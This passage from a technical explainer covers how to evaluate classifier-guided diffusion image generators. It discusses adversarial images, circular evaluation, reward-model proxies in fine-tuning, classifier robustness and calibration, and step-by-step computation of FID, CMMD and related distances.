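Their experiments support the warning about direct optimisation better than the one about selection, because the scores of 900 and 986 came from following the classifier's gradient, not from choosing among finished models. Selection is a much weaker form of optimisation because it is limited to the existing candidates, and twenty ordinary generators may not include one that makes adversarial images. Selection is riskier with a guided diffusion model, whose sampler has already followed one classifier's gradient. Strong guidance can produce adversarial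 images, and selecting by accuracy then favours the settings that produced them.

The Inception Score also depended on details of the network that had little to do with image quality. Two versions of Inception with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet gave scores that differed by 11.5% on the same photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A slightly higher score for one setting may therefore reflect the classifier more than the generator.

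### How researchers choose and report settings

Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods published between 2022 and 2025, and 15 of them reported neither precision nor recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, so it can reveal off-distribution images that a classifier accepts. Two of the 15 papers even claim in their titles that their methods keep images on the manifold, meaning close to the real data.

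Twelve of the papers reported how many images they used to compute FID or a related distance between generated and real images. Six of these used between 1,000 and about 2,000, far fewer than the 50,000 usually recommended for FID.

Lee and Lee also judged that at least four papers had a high risk of circular evaluation, in which the network that guides the sampler, or a very similar one, also scores the results. FreeDoM, for example, used the same networks to steer the images and to measure how well they met the condition. MPGD used the same face-recognition network for both.

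Many of the surveyed papers lacked the measures needed to notice the problem, but it may not have occurred in all of them. Most at least reported FID, and several dealt with tasks such as sharpening blurred photographs, where target-class accuracy is not the main measure. The survey does not count how many papers chose their settings by accuracy. Lee and Lee used the survey to argue for their own evaluation method, so they had an interest in finding gaps.

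One of the 17 papers describes its search in detail. Ye, Lin and colleagues, in *TFG* (2024), combined five earlier training-free methods into a single algorithm with many adjustable settings. They fixed some of these in advance and searched for three numbers: two guidance strengths and the amount of smoothing applied to the classifier. The search had four steps:

1. Start with values so small that the sampler is almost unguided.
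2. Double each of the three numbers separately, which gives up to three new combinations for every current one.
3. Generate a small batch with each new combination and keep the combinations with the best results.
4. Repeat until the best combinations stop changing or the search reaches its maximum number of rounds.

The procedure can pick the best results by accuracy, FID or a mixture of the two. Ye and colleagues used accuracy in their main comparison so that every method would be judged in the same way. They allowed up to six rounds, with an eighth of the usual number of images.

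In the corgi example, such a search would overshoot. It would start at s = 0.25 and double s to 0.5 and then to 1, where the generated pictures match real corgis exactly. Accuracy there is only 84.1%, so the search would continue to 2 and then to 4, where practically every picture passes but the squared distance is 9. If the search used the distance instead of accuracy, it would stop at 1.

Ye and colleagues reported both accuracy and FID for the finished methods, which makes it possible to see how often the two disagree:

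| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFG | 52.0% | 91.7 | 40.9% | 176 |
| DPS | 50.1% | 172 | 38.8% | 193 |
| UGD | 45.9% | 94.2 | 25.5% | 205 |
| MPGD | 38.0% | 88.3 | 6.8% | 239 |
| FreeDoM | 34.8% | 135 | 19.7% | 200 |
| LGD | 32.2% | 102 | 11.5% | 210 |

On CIFAR-10, DPS has the second-highest accuracy and by far the worst FID. MPGD has the best FID, but three methods beat it on accuracy. On ImageNet, the two measures rank the six methods almost identically, and TFG is best on both. They may agree there because guidance was still too weak, as no method exceeded 41% accuracy. In the corgi example too, accuracy and distance improve together until s = 1. The CIFAR-10 result for DPS is not clear evidence that selecting by accuracy does harm, because Ye and colleagues used the settings from the original papers wherever those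 papers gave them.

It is difficult to achieve both accuracy and realism, and a search that uses only one of them to choose settings can sacrifice the other. Ye and colleagues defend their emphasis on accuracy by pointing out that an unguided model already makes realistic images, so realism is not the aim of guidance. Realism alone would be a poor criterion, since it could favour no guidance at all. But accuracy alone is a poor criterion too, because Barratt and Sharma's altered images show that a high classifier score is also easy to get if realism does not matter.

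Large searches over settings can be run without a classifier's labels. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024), which steers a model using a weaker version of the same model, describes a search over guidance weights from 1.00 to 3.50 in steps of 0.05 and four other settings. The researchers ran the search once to minimise FID and once to minimise a similar distance based on a different feature extractor, DINOv2, using about 30,000 evaluations in total. They evaluated the settings near the best result two more times to allow for random variation.

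### Reward models and other automatic scores

Many text-to-image developers use scores that are not based on class labels, such as those from a reward model. A reward model is a network trained to predict how people would rate an image, for example for beauty or for how well it matches a prompt. These scores are also proxies, so choosing settings by them carries the same risk.

*CACFG* (2026) contains a case in which the score supplied no gradient. The paper proposes a correction to classifier-free guidance, meant to keep samples closer to real images, and tests it on two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. Corrected images did better than uncorrected ones on three automatic measures of image quality at every guidance strength, but uncorrected images scored higher on HPSv2, a reward model trained on human preferences. The paper attributes this to a failure of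 HPSv2 rather than a real advantage of uncorrected guidance. That is plausible, but the paper was written to support the correction, and the three quality measures are also proxies, so only human raters could settle which images people prefer.

Most of the other evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers retrain the generator itself to raise a score. Fine-tuning optimises the score much more strongly than choosing a guidance strength does, but developers still have to decide which version of the model to keep. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge*, compared seven fine-tuning methods, including their own. They trained a model with each method until its images scored about 6.0 on a learned measure of beauty, up from 5.5 for the original model. The final scores were all between 5.96 and 6.07, but FID ranged from 49 to 101. The method with the highest beauty score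 had the worst FID, but the method with the second-highest had the second-best FID, so the main finding is that methods with nearly equal scores can differ twofold in FID.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, asked people to judge the results of fine-tuning the image generator FLUX.1 with a method called Flow-GRPO. The reward came from text-recognition software that checked whether the words in the picture matched those in the prompt. The score rose from 0.58 for the original model to 0.87 partway through training and 0.95 later on.

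The software had trouble with slanted text. In one example, it gave a score of only 0.50 to text that was correct but slanted. Flow-GRPO raised the score by making the text large and straight, until the text crowded out the rest of the picture. In another example, a map lost all its details and became a giant banner.

Wang and colleagues showed 21 people 20 groups of four images and asked them to pick the best in each group. The groups contained one image from each of these models:

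| Model | Text-recognition score | Chosen for overall quality | Chosen for matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 33.1% | 26.7% |
| GDRO, their own method | 0.87 | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier version | 0.87 | 17.9% | 16.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later version | 0.95 | 8.1% | 9.5% |

The remaining answers were ties. Selecting by the text-recognition score would therefore have meant choosing the version that people liked least. The higher score also didn't visibly improve the text. When people were asked about the accuracy of the writing, 83% of the answers were ties between the fine-tuned models. The percentages do not measure each model's quality separately, because all four images competed for the same votes and the two Flow-GRPO versions may have split theirs. But the later version also did worse than the earlier one when the two competed directly.

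A common remedy is to add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the fine-tuned model's outputs become less like the original model's. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that the penalty mostly slows the process. Models trained with and without it showed similar faults, such as repeated styles or missing backgrounds, when they reached similar rewards.

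The one-feature corgi example shows why this can happen. An accuracy of 97.7% requires s = 2, however slowly the optimisation gets there. A penalty could stop the optimisation earlier, but only one of the right size would stop it at s = 1, and finding that size requires some way to recognise the right answer. With many features, a penalty might also steer the model towards a less harmful way of getting the same score. Liang and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, though their comparison is qualitative.

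Liang and colleagues had more success combining rewards. When they trained only on GenEval, an automatic check that the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position, the model often left out the background. Adding a human-preference score produced fuller scenes. The model could still return to the shortcuts if trained long enough, and they recommend stopping early.

Stopping early requires a measure other than the reward, which may keep rising as the images get worse. Wang and colleagues built one by combining the text-recognition score with ratings from UnifiedReward, a separate reward model. For Flow-GRPO, this corrected score was 0.55 for the earlier version and 0.48 for the later one, so it favoured the earlier version, as the human raters did. But in a second experiment, with GenEval as the reward, UnifiedReward's rating for how well images matched their prompts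 kept rising as the pictures lost detail, because the prompts mentioned only the main objects. They therefore had to leave that rating out of the corrected score for GenEval.

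## Choosing the classifier that guides and the classifier that checks

A guided sampler needs a classifier whose gradients make an image look more like the requested class. Measuring target-class accuracy requires a second classifier that does not share the first one's mistakes. Accuracy on real photographs is a poor basis for choosing either classifier.

### Why accurate classifiers can guide badly

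Sahu and colleagues show how an accurate classifier can have useless gradients. They start with the true class probability p(y | x) and add a faint ripple along one coordinate of the image, x₁:

p̂(y | x) = p(y | x) · (1 + δ · sin(n · x₁))

The ripple changes the probability by at most a fraction δ, so a small δ leaves the predictions almost unchanged. But guidance uses the slope of the log-probability, and the ripple adds roughly δ · n · cos(n · x₁) to that slope. If δ = 1/n, raising n shrinks the ripple but not the error in the slope. In a 50-dimensional test, raising n from 10 to 1,000 cut the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the guidance term stayed near 0.34. With δ = 1/√n, the same increase in n cut the divergence about tenfold and raised the guidance error from about 4 to about 300.

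Smooth classifiers avoid this problem. Suppose the first and second derivatives of the classifier's log-probability stay within limits that also hold for the true log-probability. Sahu and colleagues prove that a KL divergence of ε² then keeps the mean squared guidance error below roughly d · ε, where d is the number of pixel values. Minimising cross-entropy lowers the divergence, so ordinary training improves the guidance of a smooth classifier, but halving the error bound requires a fourfold reduction in the divergence. They caution that typical deep networks may not meet all the conditions, so the theorem is a reason to prefer smooth classifiers but doesn't guarantee that a particular network will guide well.

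Another comparison used two noise-trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks differed only in their activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies between layers. One network's curves were smooth, and the other's had sharp corners. Their accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their losses were almost identical. A separate classifier recognised the requested digit more often in images guided by the smooth network. This result is itself a target-class accuracy, so it doesn't show that the digits looked more realistic.

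### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a more direct way to improve a classifier's gradients. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, combined it with noise training. For each training image, they did the following:

1. Add noise to the image, as for any noise-trained classifier.
2. Change the noisy image in up to seven small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Keep the total change within a fixed distance, and stop as soon as the classifier gets the label wrong.
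3. Train the classifier to give the altered image its original label.

When a faint texture can change the classifier's prediction, the attack tends to find it, and training then makes the classifier rely on it less. The classifier has to depend more on features that small changes cannot erase, such as the shape of a corgi's ears. Its gradient shows which changes affect its prediction most, so the gradient comes to resemble those features too. In Kawar and colleagues' pictures, the adversarially trained classifier's gradients show more of the object and less speckle than those of a standard noise-trained classifier.

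Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that adding the same function to a classifier's raw output for every class can change the gradients of those outputs without changing its loss or accuracy. But the added function also leaves the class probabilities unchanged, and guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, so the guidance would be identical. Sahu and colleagues' ripple is a better example because it changes the probabilities themselves.

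On CIFAR-10, Kawar and colleagues measured FID with 10,000 images at each guidance strength:

| Guidance strength | Standard noise-trained classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| 0.0625 | 7.65 | 7.62 |
| 0.125 | 7.62 | 7.58 |
| 0.25 | 7.65 | 7.60 |
| 0.5 | 7.87 | 7.79 |

The adversarially trained classifier did better at every strength above zero, but only by 0.03 to 0.08. It was also chosen as the best of 15 versions by FID at strength 0.25, which biases the comparison in its favor. Twelve of the 15 beat the standard classifier at that strength, so selection probably doesn't account for the whole advantage.

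The ImageNet results are more convincing. FID was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with the standard classifier and 2.85 with the adversarially trained one, each at its best guidance strength. At every strength from 0.25 to 4, the adversarially trained classifier matched or beat the standard one on both precision and recall. At strength 1, for example, its precision was 0.82 against 0.80 and its recall 0.56 against 0.53. In a survey of 200 image pairs, people preferred the adversarially trained classifier's image in 40.4% of answers and the standard classifier's in 32.4%. However, the survey used strength 1 for the adversarially trained classifier and 0.5 for the standard one, so stronger guidance may explain some of the preference.

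### Stabilising an ordinary classifier

Many people already have a classifier trained on clean images and do not want to train another. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) tested such a classifier as the guide for a sampler, using SportBalls, a synthetic set of images of balls on a white background. The classifier was 99.2% accurate on clean images but 26.7% accurate on noisy ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four kinds of ball. When it worked directly on the noisy image, its gradients at successive steps were almost at right angles, as random directions in a high-dimensional space would be, so each step pushed the image in a direction nearly unrelated to the last.

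Giving the classifier the clean-image estimate improved class FID from 127 to 103. Adding gradient smoothing over successive steps improved it further to 24, but smoothing helped only in combination with the estimate. With 64 images per method, the sample is too small for fine comparisons, but a fall from 127 to 24 is hard to attribute to chance.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, developed the method further with a running average of the gradients:

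average at this step = 0.99 · previous average + 0.01 · new gradient

Shen and colleagues' method averages gradients from altered copies of one estimate. The sampler here instead combines gradients from different steps, so consistent directions build up and those that keep changing cancel out.

They tested the method on three datasets, guiding towards "female" for the celebrity faces in CelebA and CelebA-HQ and towards baseballs for SportBalls. On CelebA, with 50,176 generated faces, the best class FID was 13.9, lower than with a noise-trained classifier. On SportBalls, with the same number of images, class FID fell from 155.2 without guidance to 18.5 with it. On the higher-resolution CelebA-HQ, they could generate only 1,024 faces. Target-class accuracy exceeded 99% and class FID fell by 7.52, while FID over the whole dataset rose by 5.1, as expected when a generator is restricted to one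 class.

The improvement may come from weaker early guidance as well as steadier gradients. The running average starts at zero, and Vaeth and colleagues deliberately left out the usual correction for this. Even with a constant gradient, the average would reach only 63% of its full size after 100 of their CelebA sampler's 400 steps. Dandapanthula and Boffi's damping weakens early guidance in much the same way. Comparing the method with unaveraged gradients whose guidance strength rises at the same rate would separate the two effects.

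### Overconfidence and calibration

A classifier can also stop guiding too early. Write fᵢ for its raw output for class i and pᵢ for the resulting probability. The guidance term for class y is then

∇ log p_y = ∇f_y − Σ pᵢ · ∇fᵢ

As p_y approaches 1, the sum approaches ∇f_y and the guidance term disappears. In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) found that, for the most confident quarter of their samples, an ordinary classifier was almost certain of the class during much of the sampling process, so those images received little guidance while still unfinished.

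One remedy is to calibrate the classifier, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Javid and colleagues fine-tuned a noise-trained classifier with an extra loss meant to do this, and FID on ImageNet fell from 6.15 to 5.94 with 10,000 images. However, calibration is a doubtful explanation for the gain. For each image, the extra loss is √((c − a)² + β), where c is the confidence, a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is a smoothing constant. If the classifier is right 80% of the time on some group of images and β is small, the average loss on that group is lowest at a confidence close to 100%, not 80%, so the loss could encourage overconfidence.

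The other remedy needs no training and changes the sampling by adding a penalty that grows as the classifier's probabilities move away from a fixed set of probabilities, which gives the requested class a little over 10% and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. When the classifier is nearly certain, the penalty counteracts further increases in confidence. With 50,000 images, the best version lowered FID from 2.37 to 2.27 for a ResNet-50 and from 2.19 to 2.13 for the larger ResNet-101. Recall rose by 0.02 in both cases and precision did not change.

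These ordinary classifiers, working on clean-image estimates, reached lower FIDs than Kawar and colleagues' 2.85 at the same image size and number of sampling steps. Adversarial training is therefore not essential, and someone who already has a suitable classifier should first try the sampling changes, which take less compute. However, the ImageNet generators in these comparisons already took class labels as input, so the classifier only had to refine the result. When the generator takes no labels, the classifier alone has to supply the class, and Vaeth and colleagues' experiments are more relevant.

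### Why a second network is not an independent check

The checking classifier has to be a different network from the guiding one. The sampler raises the guiding classifier's probability for the class over hundreds of steps, so a high final probability mostly shows that the optimisation worked. Vaeth and colleagues' figure of over 99% comes from the guiding classifier, so it is circular in the way Lee and Lee warned about in their survey.

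An adversarial image that fools one classifier often fools others too, so using a different network for the check does not make it independent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to brittle features, which are patterns that help predict the class of real photographs but that tiny changes can reverse. Networks that learn from similar photographs tend to pick up similar brittle features. To test this, the researchers trained five kinds of network on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, labeled with the classes it mistook them for. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

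A network's training method may matter more than its architecture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that brittle features lose most of their usefulness when transferred between training methods, and that adversarial images hardly transfer either. If the guiding classifier was trained on labelled photographs, a promising checker is a simple classifier built on DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, is another candidate, but CMMD also uses CLIP, so someone using both would have two measures with the same weaknesses. Training the checker on a different set of photographs should also help, since the brittle features come from the data.

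Using several checking classifiers is safer than relying on one. In the corgi example, u measures how much a picture looks like a corgi and v is a texture that real photographs lack. The four classifiers below all label 84.1% of real corgis correctly, but they respond differently to the texture:

| The classifier answers "corgi" when | Adversarial pictures (average u = 0, v = 0.5) | Exaggerated corgis (average u = 2, v = 0) |
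|---|---|---|
| u + 4v > 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| u + 3v > 0 | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| u > 0 | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| u − 4v > 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Someone who used only the first two classifiers would see them agree and might conclude that the adversarial pictures were good. Adding either of the others would reveal the problem. Reporting each classifier's accuracy separately is therefore better than averaging them, because a large disagreement is a sign that the pictures may be adversarial.

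### Real photographs as the benchmark

All four classifiers accept the exaggerated corgis, and the only sign of trouble is that accuracy on them is 97.7%, well above the 84.1% on real ones. Accuracy on generated images should therefore match accuracy on real images, not exceed it. *On Improving the Performance of Glitch Classification for Gravitational Wave Detection* (2022) applies this principle to generated images of detector noise, on which a classifier's accuracy should ideally be close to its accuracy on real validation images. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) ran its checking classifier on held-out real scans to get an upper reference for the generated ones.

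The real photographs should be resized and cropped in the same way as the generated pictures, and they should come from the requested class because some classes are much harder to recognise than others. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so if the true accuracy is 84.1%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 5 percentage points. A generator that scores 90% may not really be above the benchmark. Averaging over many classes, or collecting more photographs of one class, gives a more precise estimate.

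### Training on generated images and testing on real ones

Training a classifier on real images and testing it on generated ones gives target-class accuracy. Training it on generated images and testing it on real ones is a much harder test, which shows whether the generated images contain what a classifier needs to recognise the real classes. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) proposed using both tests to evaluate GANs, the older family of generators that includes WGAN.

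Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied the reversed test to large ImageNet generators. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images and measured its accuracy on the real validation photographs. They called this accuracy the classification accuracy score.

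They also varied truncation, a setting of the GAN BigGAN-deep that limits how extreme its random inputs can be. Low truncation, like strong guidance, tends to produce better-looking but less varied pictures.

| Training images | Inception Score | FID | Classification accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 331.8 | 2.47 | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 339.1 | 20.75 | 5.1% |
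| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 214.6 | 7.42 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 109.4 | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2.0 | 49.5 | 28.67 | 41.0% |

Someone choosing a truncation setting by Inception Score would pick 0.2, where the generated images score higher than real photographs. Yet a classifier trained on those images correctly labelled only one in twenty real photographs. Testing on real photographs also reveals failures in particular classes. A classifier trained on images generated at truncation 1.5 recognised none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

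Pictures that merely fool a classifier should do badly on this test. Suppose a generator produces "corgis" and "other dogs" with the same distribution of u, but gives the corgis a texture of v = 0.5 and the other dogs v = −0.5. A classifier trained on these pictures can tell the classes apart only by texture. In real photographs v is always zero, so the classifier has to guess, and its accuracy is 50% instead of 84.1%. In practice it may do better than guessing, because some adversarial textures are brittle features that real photographs also contain. Networks trained on the falsely labelled images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* classified some real photographs correctly.

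The reversed test can miss exaggeration. If the generated corgis average u = 3 and the other dogs −3, the best boundary between them is still u = 0, so a classifier trained on them scores the full 84.1% on real photographs. Ravuri and Vinyals also point out that a generator that mixes realistic pictures with pure noise could still get a good score, and that one that memorised its training set would match the real photographs exactly.

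In 2019, training the classifier on Google's cloud service cost about $15 if it took ten hours, or $85 if it took 45 minutes. With a diffusion model, generating the pictures may cost more. Vaeth and colleagues needed three to seven hours on one graphics card to generate about 50,000 small pictures. At that rate, replacing ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs would take roughly 75 to 180 hours for each guidance strength. The test also needs generated pictures of every class, because if only the corgis were generated, the classifier could learn to recognise generated pictures instead of corgis.

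Researchers have nevertheless used the test to choose guidance settings. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) adapted Google's text-to-image model Imagen to ImageNet and generated 1.2 million pictures at each of several strengths of classifier-free guidance. A weight of 1.25, which adds only a little guidance, gave both the best FID and the best classification accuracy score. A classifier trained on their final pictures reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for one trained on real photographs.

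They found that FID and the classification accuracy score were highly correlated across their settings, whereas Ravuri and Vinyals found almost no correlation across BigGAN-deep's truncation levels. It would therefore be risky to assume that FID can replace the reversed test for a new generator. A smaller version of the test takes less compute. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026), for example, uses ImageNet-100, which has a tenth as many classes.

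### What target-class accuracy can still show

Target-class accuracy can show whether guidance had any effect. In the 2024 SportBalls experiment, the ordinary classifier that worked directly on noisy images labelled only 15.6% of the finished pictures as the requested ball, although it had guided their generation. This was enough to show that the guidance had failed, without a distance measure. High accuracy shows only that the pictures contain something the classifier responds to, which may be a corgi's ears or a texture.

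Accuracy with guidance should also be compared with accuracy without it. Women make up 64.1% of the CelebA-HQ photographs, so a generator that reproduced the collection faithfully would score about 64% without guidance. The 99% that Vaeth and colleagues achieved would then be a gain of about 35 percentage points. On SportBalls, guidance raised accuracy from 29.6% to 91.1%, a gain of 61.5 points. Someone tuning a generator can reject any guidance strength that barely improves on the unguided accuracy, but should not use accuracy to rank the strengths that remain.

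## Computing FID and CMMD

FID and CMMD use different networks to extract features and different formulas to compare them, so they can rank the same guidance settings differently.

### FID step by step

The feature extractor for FID is Inception-v3, a version of the ImageNet classifier behind the Inception Score.

1. Resize all the images, real and generated, to the network's input size of 299 by 299 pixels.
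2. Run each image through the network and keep the 2,048 numbers in its second-to-last layer, just before it computes class scores.
3. For each set of images, compute the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
4. Put these into the formula below, where r stands for real and g for generated.

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

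The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second compares the spreads (Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix). With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared Fréchet distance from the corgi example.

Crude resizing in step 1 changes the Inception features and therefore the score, as does file compression. *TRIG* (2026), a paper on measuring texture realism, cites work by Parmar, Zhang and Zhu that shows both effects. If the real images are compressed JPEGs and the generated ones are not, part of the FID will reflect the file format.

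The formula equals the true Fréchet distance only if both sets of features are Gaussian, and real features are not. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three statistical tests on the Inception features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and all three overwhelmingly rejected the assumption. The features probably form clusters instead, because the network's last layer has to separate them into a thousand classes.

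FID can miss differences between distributions because it falsely assumes that image features are normally distributed. Two very different sets of features can share a mean and covariance, in which case their FID is zero. The assumption cannot make identical distributions look different, because their means and covariances are the same.

### CMMD step by step

CMMD uses the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on comparing images in pairs. A function called a kernel measures how similar two feature vectors are. CMMD uses the Gaussian kernel:

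k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 when the vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. If x and x′ are real images and y and y′ are generated ones, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

The three averages measure similarity among the real images, among the generated images, and between the two sets. When both sets come from the same distribution, the averages are equal and the result is zero.

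Jayasumana and colleagues specify the rest of the procedure:

1. Resize the images for the CLIP model ViT-L/14@336px, which takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels.
2. Run each image through the model and scale the resulting vector to length 1.
3. Compute the three averages with σ = 10.
4. Multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

For m real and n generated images, they give this estimator:

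1/(m(m − 1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. An image compared with itself always scores 1, so including these pairs would make the images in each set look more alike than they are. Without them the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples equals the true value. The estimate can be slightly negative when the two sets are very similar.

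The kernel distance between two sets of 30,000 images involves 900 million real–generated pairs, a calculation modern chips handle well. With 30,000 images and features already extracted, it took 0.07 seconds on Google's hardware, while the Fréchet distance took 7 seconds. Both times are negligible compared with the hours a diffusion model may need to generate the images.

### Both distances in the corgi example

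Real corgis follow N(1, 1) in the corgi example, and guidance of strength s produces pictures that follow N(s, 1). With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, each of the three averages has an exact formula. The difference between two independent draws from the same distribution has variance 2, which gives a within-set average of 1/√3. The average between the sets is exp(−(s − 1)²/6)/√3. Therefore

MMD² = 1.155 · (1 − exp(−(s − 1)²/6))

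This is 0 at s = 1, 0.18 at s = 2 and 0.56 at s = 3. The squared Fréchet distances are 0, 1 and 4, so choosing s by either measure gives s = 1, whereas accuracy keeps rising with s.

The kernel distance can also detect differences that the Fréchet distance misses. Suppose a generator produces only +1 and −1, with equal probability, and the real data follow N(0, 1). Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero. The average kernel value is (1 + e⁻²)/2 = 0.568 within the generated set, 0.577 within the real set and 0.551 between them. The squared discrepancy is 0.568 + 0.577 − 2 · 0.551, which is about 0.044 when calculated from the unrounded averages.

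In *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues describe a two-dimensional version. They replaced one round Gaussian cloud with four smaller clouds and moved them steadily apart, shrinking them to keep the overall mean and covariance the same. The Fréchet distance stayed at zero, while the kernel distance rose at every step.

The kernel's width affects how well the kernel distance detects such differences. A narrower kernel responds to finer differences, as *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Noise Classifier* (2024) explains. The table below compares widths 1 and 10.

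| Generated values | Real values | Squared Fréchet distance | MMD², width 1 | MMD², width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(2, 1), exaggerated | N(1, 1) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.0097 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5, too little variety | N(1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.00004 |
| +1 or −1 | N(0, 1) | 0 | 0.044 | 0.000000007 |

At width 10, the kernel distance responds almost entirely to the difference in means.

CMMD itself uses a wide kernel. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is at most 4, so with σ = 10 the kernel always lies between 0.98 and 1. Over such a narrow range the exponential is almost a straight line, and the formula simplifies to

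CMMD ≈ 10 · ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖²

With its standard settings, CMMD is close to the squared distance between the average CLIP vectors of the two sets. Jayasumana and colleagues prefer the Gaussian kernel because it can in principle detect differences in moments of every order, but at the standard width the higher orders have very little weight. They found that changing the width had little effect on the overall trends.

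The average vector still partly reflects variety. For vectors of length 1, the squared length of the average equals 1 minus their total variance. A generator that repeats one picture has an average vector of length 1, whereas a varied set has a shorter one, so the repetition raises CMMD. But CMMD will be close to zero for two sets that have the same average and differ only in how their features combine.

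### KID and the DINOv2 distance

Two other common measures each change one component of FID.

| Measure | Feature extractor | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception-v3 | Fréchet |
| KID | Inception-v3 | MMD with a cubic kernel |
| DINOv2 Fréchet distance | DINOv2 | Fréchet |
| CMMD | CLIP | MMD with a Gaussian kernel |

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses FID's features with the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features (Napolitano and Nguyen, 2026, *Gram-MMD*). It needs no Gaussian assumption and has an unbiased estimator, which helps when there are few images. KID compares averages of products of up to three features, so it captures slightly more than FID's means and covariances. It would still be zero for the two-point generator above, because that generator first differs from N(0, 1) in the average of the fourth power.

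The DINOv2 Fréchet distance applies FID's formula to features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, so it depends less on ImageNet's thousand classes. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Stein and colleagues in which FID underrated diffusion models' pictures of faces compared with human judges. A network trained to classify ImageNet may represent faces poorly because ImageNet is not a collection of faces. Like FID, the DINOv2 distance cannot distinguish between sets whose features have the same means and covariances. Its values are much larger than FID's, so the two cannot be compared directly.

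### Why fooling images usually raise the distance

A checking classifier only labels each picture, whereas FID compares generated and real pictures on 2,048 features and CMMD compares them on 768. Pictures that pass the classifier because of an unusual texture will often have unusual values for some of these features, which shifts the mean. If the sampler repeats the same successful pose, the features vary too little. If it leaves out puppies or corgis seen from behind, part of the real distribution is missing. The second row of the table above shows the effect of reduced variety. The average is exactly right and 97.7% of the pictures would pass the classifier, but the squared Fréchet distance is 0.25 instead of 0.

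However, the distance can only reflect what the extractor responds to. Take the adversarial pictures from the corgi example, whose corgi feature u follows N(0, 1) and whose texture v is always 0.25. Real corgis have u from N(1, 1) and v = 0. The result depends on the extractor:

| The extractor's output | Squared Fréchet distance from real corgis | MMD², width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.18 |
| v | 0.06 | 0.06 |
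| u + 4v | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the texture raises the extractor's output by exactly enough to make up for what the pictures lack in u. The extractor has the same weakness as the classifier that accepts a picture when u + 4v > 0, so both distances are zero. An extractor that responded only to u would detect these pictures, but it would give a distance of zero to pictures with the right u and any amount of false texture.

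Inception is at particular risk of sharing the guiding classifier's weaknesses because both are ImageNet classifiers. Lee and Kim (2026) note in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* that a single linear layer turns the features used for FID into class scores. An image can therefore raise Inception's corgi score only by moving those features in a direction that the layer associates with corgis, where the features of real corgis also tend to lie. An adversarial texture that fools both the guiding classifier and Inception may thus move the generated features towards the real ones and lower the FID. This is a reason to use at least one extractor that was not trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP meets that condition, but it would be a poor choice if it also guided the sampler.

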